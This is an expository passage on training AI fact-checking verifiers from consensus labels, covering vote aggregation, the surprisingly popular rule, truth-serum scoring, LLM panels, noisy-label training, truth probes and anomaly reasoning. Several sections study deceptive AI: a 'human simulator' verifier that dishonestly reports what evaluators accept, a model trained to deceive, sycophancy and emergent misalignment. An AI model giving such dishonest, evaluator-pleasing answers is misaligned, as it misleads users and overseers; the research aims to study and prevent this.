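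A developer can try to improve on a simple vote by giving more weight to better labellers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method, which needs no answer key. The software provisionally treats the majority answers as correct and counts how often each labeller gave them. It uses those counts to weight the votes and work out a new probability that each claim is true, then recounts each labeller's errors against the new answers. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing. The full method estimates separate error rates for true and false claims. In a simpler version, each labeller has one accuracy, a, and a vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by a/(1 − a). A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time therefore multiplies the odds by 9, compared with 1.5 for someone who is right 60% of the time.

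The method works well when labellers make different mistakes. Suppose Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan and Eve judge ten claims. Dan and Eve are always right, while Ann, Bob and Cat each get three claims wrong, and no two of them get the same claim wrong. The majority is then right every time, so the software correctly scores Dan and Eve at ten out of ten and the other three at seven.

Now suppose that Ann, Bob and Cat make the same mistake on the same three claims, outvoting Dan and Eve three to two each time. Ann, Bob and Cat agree with the majority ten times out of ten, and Dan and Eve only seven times, so the method gives more weight to the wrong people. To avoid treating anyone as infallible, a developer might add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each labeller's count. The odds that a vote is right are then 11 to 1 for Ann, Bob and Cat, and 2 to 1 for Dan and Eve. On each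 disputed claim, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are (11 × 11 × 11)/(2 × 2), or about 333 to 1, so the method gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.7% even though the vote was only three to two.

Further rounds don't help, because the new answers match the old ones. Starting from the right answers would not help much either. If Dan and Eve are right, three people made identical errors, which is very unlikely under a model that assumes independent errors. Under that model, this explanation fits the votes about 450 times worse than the one in which only Dan and Eve made mistakes.

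The developer needs some information from outside the votes. The developer can, for example, mix in test claims whose answers have been established by other means, as Huang and colleagues did with their specialists. The test should include some popular misconceptions, because Ann, Bob and Cat will pass it if it contains only easy claims.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Most people who don't know the capital of Pennsylvania guess Philadelphia, because it is large and famous. The capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to get the right answer from a group in which most people are wrong, without knowing who is reliable. Each person answers two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital, and what percentage of the others will say that it is. The organiser averages the predictions and chooses the "surprisingly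 popular" answer, which is the one that received more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) work through the example with invented numbers in *Consensus is Not Verification*. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of the group to say yes. The other 20% know about Harrisburg and say no, but they realise that most people will be fooled and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for no. But 20% of people say no, which is more than predicted, so the rule chooses no. The rule doesn't always overturn the majority. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, yes won more votes than predicted and was correct.

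Asking people how confident they are would not have been enough, because people on both sides of the Philadelphia question were about equally confident in the experiment. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method can always find the right answer from votes and confidence alone. In their example, two thirds of people answer yes to each of two questions. On both questions the yes voters are 67% sure and the no voters 83% sure, yet the right answer is no to the first and yes to the second. Only people's predictions of the vote differ, averaging 81% yes on the first question and 42% on the second, while the actual vote is 67% yes on both.

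In the proof for yes-or-no questions, let v be the share of people who vote for the right answer, and w the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. Evidence for an answer is more common when the answer is true, so v is larger than w. Someone who gives the right answer probability q will predict that it gets qv + (1 − q)w of the vote, which is less than v unless the person is certain. The average prediction for the right answer is therefore too low, which makes that answer surprisingly popular.

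This argument assumes a large group of honest people who share background knowledge, have independent private evidence, and know how people would vote if the answer were yes and if it were no. Real people need not meet these conditions exactly, since the rule still works if they predict the vote only for the answer they think more likely. If some predict at random, the result moves towards the majority's choice.

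Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues also tested it on dermatologists judging photographs of skin lesions and on people estimating the prices of modern art. The art results show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the individual voters. Gallery professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. An average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

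These gains come from questions on which majorities often fail. Each question about capitals named the state's largest city, which people often mistake for the capital. For the general knowledge test, the researchers chose 80 questions, and the majority had been wrong on 39 of them in pilot surveys. The rule would have far fewer errors to correct in a field where nearly all accepted claims are true.

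The rule can also favour cranks. Suppose 4% of a group deny that HIV causes AIDS. The other 96% expect only 1% to deny it, while the deniers expect 20%. The average prediction is about 1.8%, so denial is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it. The rule fails here because most of the group has misjudged how many deniers there are. It would also have been little use on continental drift in 1930, because geologists knew that most of their colleagues rejected the theory. Their predictions would probably have been close to the actual vote, and any small difference could have been noise. And if nobody in the group has the relevant evidence, there is no informed minority for the rule to find. A surprisingly popular answer is a good reason to check a claim, but a developer shouldn't use it as the label without checking.

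### Rewarding honest dissent

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the surprisingly popular rule is designed for people who don't answer strategically. A labeller who wants "no" to win could predict a very low vote for it. Payment can also distort the answers themselves. If a developer pays labellers for matching the majority, someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania has a reason to say Philadelphia.

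Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, had already devised a scoring system for this. Each person again gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The first part of the score is log(x/y), where x is the share of people who gave the same answer and y is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for that share. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In the invented Philadelphia example, people who know about Harrisburg score 1.11 and everyone else scores −0.28. If the others are honest and the group is large, an honest answer gives the best expected score, even for someone who expects to be in the minority.

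Some evidence suggests that the system works on people. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants reported which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Participants whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth-serum score to train language models, aiming to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. For each true-or-false question, a model with three billion parameters wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". Training then favoured the responses with higher scores, without using the correct answers. When a user stated an opinion, the model changed its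 answer on 23% of test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the test had only 100 questions, and three of the four other models showed no significant improvement. Training on correct answers worked slightly better and used about an eightieth of the computation.

This method can make a model stick to what it believes, but all 64 responses come from the same model and share its errors. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs, such as the honest LatGPT's belief that heliocentrism is false.

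In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use a related method that scores each model's answer by how much it helps a separate model predict the other models' answers. They trained a model with eight billion parameters to deceive, then used these scores to recover most of the accuracy it had lost. The predicting model was about sixty times smaller than the deceptive one. Their proof covers a model that lies while the others are honest, and they leave collusion as an open problem. Models that share an honest mistake could cause a similar problem, since their wrong answers may predict each other very well.

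### When the labellers are language models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use language models, often in panels, to judge the output of AI systems. A panel can label claims quickly, but its members have often learned from much of the same text.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested panels of five open models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered each question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The researchers combined the votes in five ways, including majority vote, weighting by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule, but none was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models predicted other models' votes much better than their confidence predicted whether an answer was right. They could therefore make the vote predictions that the surprisingly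 popular rule uses, but the panels rarely contained the informed minority it relies on.

Shared knowledge explains only part of this agreement. The researchers also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35.

On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's answer was right 80% of the time. This figure is a poor guide to ordinary claims, because there were only 35 questions and they came from a benchmark whose creators had deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong. It is still a warning that the rule can fail badly with models, and a developer can't tell from the votes alone when it is failing.

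Panels do better on some other tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models chose among 12 solutions to each problem, all written by one strong model. On every benchmark, agreement across the panel was a better guide than a single model acting as verifier. Where it helped most, the panel chose a right answer for 56.7% of problems, while the writing model's most frequent answer was right for 36.7%. One reason may be that a difficult calculation has many possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes rarely agree. On a true-or-false claim, any two models that are wrong must give the same answer. Models can still converge on an error in calculations. When several models in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study got a question from a standard mathematics test wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

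Letting the models talk to each other can hide disagreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took records of 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao matched each group with a group of AI agents, each starting from one participant's original answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for the agents in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, so that the agents could not rely on remembering the well-known answer. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

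A developer should therefore collect each model's answer before that model sees the others' answers. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, full agreement fell from 87% to 31% in chat mode, though only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. Separate answers can reveal a lot of disagreement that a single label for each claim would hide. Lenz Research had five leading models rate 997 claims that users had submitted to a fact-checking platform, using a five-point scale from true to false. The models reached no consensus on 63% of the claims, and on 23% the two most distant verdicts were at least two steps apart.

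### What to store with each label

A badly designed form can exclude a correct minority's answer before anyone counts the votes. In 1982 the examiners for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, asked a puzzle that Qiu and colleagues use in their slides: how many times does a circle turn as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius? The examiners thought the answer was the obvious one, 3, but it is 4. Since 4 was not among the choices, students who had worked it out could not give it. Labellers need a way to say that none of the options is right, that the claim is ambiguous, or that they don't know.

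The developer should keep every vote, including abstentions, and record people's answers both before and after any discussion. The fact-checkers described earlier, who discuss a statement until they agree, may disagree at first in ways their published verdict doesn't show. Missing answers also affect how much agreement is measured. In Shao's human groups, the rate of full consensus ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how he counted people who stayed silent or did not submit a final answer. With the original votes, a later developer can train on the share of people who voted "true", such as 60%, instead of a single "true" label, try a new way of combining answers, or find all the claims on which a respected minority dissented.

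Each labeller should have a stable code in place of a name, so that researchers can estimate how reliable someone is on a particular subject without exposing people who hold unpopular views. Asking labellers to predict how others will vote is also worthwhile, because nobody can reconstruct those predictions later. This need not take long. In Prelec and colleagues' general knowledge test, people took an average of 17 seconds to give an answer, a confidence level and a prediction.

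The record needs two dates, one for the judgment and one for the latest evidence that the labeller considered. A medical claim may have deserved the label "supported" in 2005 but not after a large trial in 2015. Without dates, a developer can't tell whether the original labeller made a mistake or the evidence changed. Dates also let a developer run a backtest, which gives a verifier only what was known at some past date and checks whether the verifier revises the claims that were later overturned.

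Sources and reasons take the most effort to collect, but they can resolve cases that the votes can't. Suppose the record shows that Ann, Bob and Cat all relied on the same old textbook, while Dan and Eve each relied on a different recent study. The developer could reasonably count the first three as one source, so that Dan and Eve's side goes from losing three to two to leading two to one. If the publisher later corrects the textbook, the developer can find every label that depended on it. And if Dan and Eve wrote down why they disagreed, someone can check their reasons.

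## Training: whether the verifier learns truth or acceptance

However carefully a developer stores the labels, training on them can produce either a verifier that gives true answers or one that predicts what the labellers would say. Suppose doctors labelled 1,000 medical claims in 1980 and got 970 right. On the other 30, they repeated mistakes that nearly all doctors made at the time, such as believing that bacteria can't live in the stomach. A verifier that always gave the true answer would match 970 of the labels, while one that predicted what a doctor of 1980 would say would match all 1,000, so training would favour the second.

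If the developer somehow knew which 30 labels were bad and removed them, the two verifiers would only tie. Both would match the remaining 970 labels, but they would still give opposite answers about bacteria in the stomach.

The verifier that predicts doctors' answers is a human simulator. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the term in a 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned about things its trainers can't check. Like the dishonest LatGPT, a human simulator may give answers that contradict what it has learned. It may have inferred from the data on relapsing ulcers that an infection is likely, yet still give the answer its evaluators would accept.

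### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a developer can't be certain of avoiding the simulator if training relies only on feedback about answers. In their model of training, each question is about a fact, Y, such as whether a claim is true. An evaluator looks at the available evidence and reaches a verdict, E. The verifier looks at its own evidence and gives an answer, D, earning a reward of 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator can't reward the verifier for matching Y when Y is hidden from the evaluator too.

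Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the verifier considers most probable. An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy is honest but mistaken when the linesman gets a call wrong. Honesty is still worth having because, as they also prove, a capable enough system with enough evidence to settle a question will be right whenever it is honest.

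The theorem has a version for flawed feedback. Suppose the verifier's evidence makes it 80% likely that bacteria live in the stomach, but the verifier can tell that the evaluator trusts an old study and has a 95% chance of marking the claim false. Answering "true" earns 0.05 on average, and answering "false" earns 0.95. A verifier that maximizes reward will therefore dishonestly answer "false". Friedl and colleagues call such evaluator mistakes learnable, because the verifier can predict them. Random slips do less harm. If the evaluator has the same 10% chance of slipping on every claim, the verifier still earns most by giving the answer it thinks is correct.

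A verifier can learn to predict what people accept, rather than what is true, even if every training label is correct. Suppose a human engineer labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and the examples are simple enough that every label is right. An ideal honest verifier, which reports whether the code is correct, and an ideal simulator, which predicts the engineer's label, would give the same answers throughout training and both earn full reward. Their answers would differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one verifier over another when both earn full reward, it may produce the simulator.

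The theorem rules out certainty that training has produced an honest verifier, but it gives no probability. It is consistent with a method that produces an honest verifier 99 times in 100 and with one that does so once in 100. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and it reaches some solutions more easily than others. If reporting the truth were easier to learn than predicting evaluators, training might usually produce the honest verifier. But this is not obvious, since language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people think. Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either verifier, so the theorem is best read as a limit on what developers can guarantee.

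The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a source of better feedback. It assumes that the verifier and its evaluators describe the world in the same terms, which probably makes the problem look easier than it is. A verifier that worked out the structure of quasicrystals in 1982 would have needed the idea of order without repetition, which its labellers had no word for.

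### Random and shared label errors

The damage from wrong labels depends more on their pattern than on their number, as Wilson, Huang and Huang show in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A right answer normally gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If each reward is flipped at random with probability e, where e is below one half, a right answer gets 1 − e on average and a wrong answer gets e, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e. Training compares each answer with the average for its problem, so only this gap matters. The average update to the model's parameters therefore points in the same direction as it would with correct labels, but is 1 − 2e times as large. With 30% of the rewards flipped, it is 40% as large.

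The same factor appears when a verifier learns from true-or-false labels with the −log p penalty. If the evidence makes a claim true with probability q, and labellers flip their answers at random with probability e, the label will be "true" with probability e + (1 − 2e)q. The penalty pushes the verifier's score towards that probability. If labellers flip 30% of their answers, the verifier scores a claim that is certainly true at 0.7 and one that is certainly false at 0.3. These scores are too cautious, but both are on the correct side of one half, and a developer who knows e can calculate q from the score.

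Errors that follow a shared rule don't cancel out. In a batch of B problems, the correct part of the update eventually grows in proportion to B, while unrelated errors grow only with the square root of B. Raising B from 100 to 10,000 can therefore make unrelated errors about ten times smaller relative to the correct part. Shared errors grow in proportion to B as well, so a larger batch is no help. Wilson and colleagues prove that, in very large batches, the part of the update that points sideways settles at

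e × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

times the size of the correct update. Here e is the share of problems with a wrong label, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the sideways error and the correct update for one problem, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors, and the correct updates, line up from one problem to the next. If the errors have nothing in common, ρ_e is zero and the sideways part vanishes.

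To test this, they took one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems and flipped some of the rewards, either at random or by a rule that picked the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated agreement between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

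| Rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the shared rule pushed the model slightly away from the right answers.

Wilson and colleagues then used a model's own majority votes as labels. The votes were sometimes wrong, but on five models their errors had so little in common that the expected update pointed in the correct direction, as nearly as the researchers could measure. A wrong label does little harm here because, in ordinary batches, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own label. The rest comes from the other problems.

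A model trained on its own majority answers can therefore come to correct some of them. Before training, one model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on its own votes for other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66. On the full test, training on votes raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

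These results come from mathematics, where a model tends to make a different mistake on each problem. Labellers who learned from the same textbook, by contrast, will reject every claim that contradicts it. Wilson and colleagues did not test widely held misconceptions, which are the errors that matter most for a verifier, but they expect training on votes to fail on them.

### Weak teachers and strong students

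Researchers who study weak-to-strong generalization try to find out when a capable model can learn from a less capable teacher and outperform it. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level when the training also reinforced its confident answers, even where they differed from the teacher's. This suggests that a verifier may already have useful knowledge that imperfect labels can bring out. But GPT-4 was unlikely to share the mistakes of a much weaker model, whereas a verifier may share the mistakes in its labels because it has learned from the writings of the same people who supply them.

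In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) explain why this difference matters, using a simplified student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. The student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent, I, and filters out the part that it can't, O. If A is the error that the student would have even with perfect labels, its total error is A + I, while the teacher's is I + O, so the student has a lower error than the teacher when O is greater than A. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

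Suppose one labeller clicks the wrong button on 10% of claims, and another always rejects claims about bacteria in the stomach, which make up 1% of the set. The first labeller is less accurate, but the verifier can't predict those mistakes from the claims, so with enough examples they average out. The second labeller's mistake is easy to represent, so the verifier will learn it. Real models aren't linear, but experiments support the same conclusion. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and Cai, found that a student's gains depend on both the teacher's accuracy and how much the student's strengths complement the teacher's.

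Comparing several teachers won't reveal an error that they all share. If three teachers put the probability of a claim at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their disagreements are the same whether the best estimate is 0.8 or 0.2. Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabelled data can't solve this problem in general, and that the developer needs some clean labels, meaning labels that are correct apart from random noise. The number needed can be modest, since choosing how much to trust each of five teachers involves at most four unknowns, however large the student is. However, no choice of weights removes an error that all five make to the same degree, because a weighted average of their answers contains it too.

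### The compression account

Compression gives another reason to hope that a verifier might favour truth over its labels. A language model learns by predicting text, and the better it predicts the text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. Correct answers in arithmetic all follow from a few rules, while a model has to memorise random mistakes one at a time. If training favours whatever compresses best, it should favour truth over scattered errors, but not over errors that follow a rule about as simple as the true one.

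In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this on small language models trained from scratch. Each mathematics problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error-generating program could have written. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a real but modest preference for the truth. Smaller models showed no preference on the same data. When all the errors for each type of problem came from a single false rule, no model favoured the correct solution, and the largest scored 48.8%.

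These results fit the compression account, but a more direct test did not support it. Krestnikov lengthened a false rule for multiplication by having it add a number from a table with 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models favoured shorter rules, the correct solution's share should have risen as the table grew, but it was 55.6% with one entry and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth depends on the length of the false rule, and now treats compression only as a motivation for the work. The one-entry result is also hard to reconcile with the account, because the model favoured the truth even though the false rule was simple and consistent. Krestnikov can't fully explain why.

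The predictability of the wrong answers mattered more. In models of 474 million parameters, the correct solution had a 54.9% share when the wrong answer was chosen at random, and 43.4% when the model could learn to predict the wrong answer from the problem. Part of that drop may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards a false system.

Consensus errors do more harm when they outnumber the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, Krestnikov's models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Scattered errors had much less effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% that its frequency would predict. These were small models trained on artificial data, so the percentages won't carry over to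 a large verifier. But the results don't support the idea that training will expose a falsehood that many people repeat in the same form.

### When self-training hardens a wrong majority

Wilson and colleagues' models improved by training on their own votes, but a similar method made a model less accurate on charts. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* used eight drawings of the same data, with different colours, fonts or plotting software, so the right answer was the same for all eight. The researchers trained the model on 250 such questions, using its most common answer to each as the label. They ran the experiment five times. Each time, the model's answers became more consistent on two types of chart left out of training, but the accuracy of its majority answer fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points.

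The way the two experiments handled labels may explain part of the difference. The chart model trained on the same 250 questions three times, with labels based on its answers before training. Wilson and colleagues took new votes from the current model at each step and kept moving to new problems. When they tried labels from the original, untrained model, these were nearly as accurate but produced far less of the correct update. The chart model's mistakes may also have been more alike than their model's. A verifier trained on a fixed set of consensus labels looks more like the chart model in both respects.

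The chart study includes a proof that agreement can identify the right answer when the wrong votes are spread out. If no single wrong answer receives more than 1/L of the wrong votes, then any answer with more than 1/L of all the votes must be right, given enough votes. If L is 3, for example, an answer with 40% of the votes must be right. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, which receives all the wrong votes, so L is 1. The threshold is then 100%, and no amount of agreement can prove that the majority is right.

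### Looking for truth inside the model

Because the impossibility theorem covers only behaviour, a developer might try to read the verifier's internal state with a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the statement is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then used them to test claims from the times of 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler.

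In Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probe gave an average score of +0.41 to statements that are true today and were accepted in the past. Claims that were accepted in the past but are now considered false, such as the claim that a luminiferous ether carries light waves, averaged −1.10. Claims that are false today and that people in the past would also have rejected averaged −0.97. Past acceptance therefore didn't raise the score of a falsehood. The model did contain information about past acceptance, since a separate probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy, but that probe used a direction in the model's internal numbers almost unrelated to the truth probe's.

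Sturgeon and colleagues also trained the model to answer as each character. Its answers were convincingly in character, but the truth probe's scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the model maintained those beliefs 14.2% of the time. A human simulator might show roughly this pattern, with one answer in its output and another in its internal state.

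Other kinds of training had a larger effect on the probe's scores. A more intensive method of character training raised them by 0.124, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62.3% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. A developer therefore can't assume that a verifier trained on mistaken labels will keep more accurate knowledge internally.

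The experiment can't show that a truth probe could find the errors in today's consensus. Llama learned from modern text, which describes the ether as a mistake. The researchers had another model write statements that were false by modern consensus, and the true statements were also true by modern standards. Truth and present acceptance therefore coincided on every claim, so a probe that detected only whether people now accept a claim would have produced the same pattern of scores.

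Distinguishing truth from current acceptance would require a set of claims that are accepted now but false, and nobody can list those with confidence. The probe has the same ambiguity as the verifier because it was trained on labels that fit both truth and acceptance. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is. Removing the labels doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed searching for an internal direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers, but "most people accept this" meets that condition almost as well as "this is true".

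A fairer test would use a model whose training text ends at an early date, such as the one with a 1913 cutoff. Researchers could train a probe using only labels from that period, then test it on claims that were accepted at the time but later rejected. If the probe rated those claims as false, that would be evidence that a probe can detect errors in the consensus behind its labels, though it might not work equally well on a modern model.

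### Abstaining when agreement is weak

One remedy is to leave out labels that have too little support. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the usual way of training on majority votes. If a share f of a model's answers match the most common one, training reinforces each matching answer with strength √((1 − f)/f). This strength is 0.33 when 90% of the answers match and 3 when only 10% do, so the least reliable majorities get the strongest reinforcement per answer.

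Their method rewards the most common answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise it rewards no answer. It also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was more uncertain than average when it produced them. With 32 votes per problem, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3% across five tests, compared with 41.6% for ordinary majority training. Most of that gain came from one test on which ordinary training broke down. A three-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on average but did slightly worse on that test.

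The method works best when wrong answers are scattered, but a true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. With two options, the winner always has at least half the votes, so the 37.5% rule never applies. The required lead of 12.5 points excludes only claims with votes closer than about 56 to 44. When Ann, Bob and Cat outvote Dan and Eve, they lead by 20 points, so their shared mistakes would still become labels. A stricter rule would exclude those claims, but no rule of this kind would have excluded the belief that stomach ulcers come from excess acid, because hardly any doctors disputed it.

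The penalty for rare answers is riskier. On a true-or-false claim, an answer with less than 12.5% of the votes is the dissenting view. The uncertainty condition would exempt a confident minority, but a correct minority may have good reason to be unsure. A developer who borrows this method for a verifier should probably keep the abstention and drop the penalty.

### Training a corrector

The other remedy is to train a second model, a corrector, on cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The corrector is given the claim, the votes and any reasons and sources the labellers recorded, and learns to estimate whether the majority's label is wrong. It might learn, for instance, that a majority is more likely to be wrong when its members all rely on the same old source, as Ann, Bob and Cat did. Unlike abstention, a corrector could overturn a label that has strong support.

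Training a model for truth rather than acceptance is easiest to try in mathematics, because the right answers are known. In *The Majority Is Not Always Right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read several proposed solutions to a problem and write a final answer, and rewarded it when that answer was correct. They balanced easy problems with hard ones so that it would learn to recover correct minority answers while keeping correct majority ones. The model did better than majority voting.

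A corrector needs training cases where the majority was right as well as cases where it was wrong, because otherwise it would learn to side with every minority. Its scores also need adjusting if wrong majorities are more common in training than in use. Suppose the majority was wrong in half of the training cases, but only 2% of the labels the corrector will check are wrong. If the corrector gives a 90% chance that a majority is wrong, the odds are 9 to 1. The odds of a wrong majority were even in training and are 1 to 49 in use, so the developer should divide the corrector's odds by 49. The result is 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%, which is high enough to justify checking the label but not replacing it.

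Suitable cases are much scarcer outside mathematics. Vladika and colleagues' medical questions include only 115 whose answers reversed, and a developer would still have to find out who had dissented before the reversal and why. The developer should keep whole topics out of training and test the corrector on them, since it could otherwise do well by remembering which famous theories were overturned. Even a corrector that does well on new topics may miss errors that nobody has challenged, because every case in its training set is an error that people eventually noticed.

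## Judging whether an anomaly should be believed

An observation can sometimes reveal a mistake that voting misses because everyone makes it. When a verifier meets an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with an accepted claim, it has to decide which to trust. It can reject the observation as a mistake, explain it in a way that saves the claim, suspend judgment until more evidence arrives, or accept the observation and give up the claim. AGM revision, the standard formal account of belief change, assumes that a reasoner always accepts new information, so it applies only after this decision.

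### How scientists respond to anomalies

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists set most anomalies aside, and that they are usually right to. Every theory conflicts with some results, and a scientist who stopped to investigate each one would get little else done. In one of his examples, Newton's theory of gravity seemed to account for only half of the rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns. In 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed adding a term to the law of gravity, but by 1749 he had found that a more careful calculation from the original law gave the right answer.

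Explaining an anomaly away can also lead to a discovery. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it. The anomaly persisted until 1915, when Einstein showed that the fault lay in Newton's law of gravity and that his own general theory of relativity accounted for the orbit.

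In 1993 the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven responses to anomalous data. People ignore the data, reject them, exclude them from the theory's scope, set them aside for later, reinterpret them to fit the theory, adjust a minor part of the theory, or replace the theory. They later added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. Only replacing the theory gives up its central claims. A language model has been trained on many examples of the other responses, so it can probably produce a plausible excuse for almost any result that conflicts with its labels. A developer can guard against this by accepting an excuse only if it has testable consequences. Those who doubted that bacteria cause ulcers met that standard, because their explanation implied that ulcers would return even after the bacteria were cleared.

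Suspending judgment on an anomaly is useful only if the verifier records it. A single odd result rarely justifies giving up a well-supported claim, so a verifier that dismisses each one without recording it will never detect that such results have accumulated.

### The odds after one, two and three anomalies

Suppose an accepted claim has a 1% chance of being false, though that rate varies widely between fields. Suppose also that an anomaly is ten times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true. The odds that the claim is false start at 1 to 99. One anomaly multiplies them by 10, giving 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. A second independent anomaly brings the odds to 100 to 99, or about 50%, and a third to 1,000 to 99, or 91%. In general, if p is the initial probability that the claim is false and each anomaly is L times likelier when it is, then n independent anomalies bring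 the odds to

Lⁿ × p / (1 − p).

If the claim had started with a 0.1% chance of being false, three such anomalies would raise that to only 50%.

The calculation changes if the results share a possible fault. Suppose all three come from one instrument, which has a 1 in 11 chance of a defect that always produces the anomaly. If the claim is false, the anomaly always appears. If the claim is true, a working instrument still produces it by mistake 1% of the time, so the chance of an anomaly in a single run is 1/11 + (10/11 × 0.01) = 0.1. The first result is therefore again ten times likelier if the claim is false. But if the claim is true, the chance of three anomalies in a row is 1/11 + (10/11 × 0.01³), or about 0.091, which is only slightly lower than the chance of one. Together, the three results multiply the odds that the claim is false by only about 11.

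| Anomalous results | Chance the claim is false, separate instruments | Chance the claim is false, one shared instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
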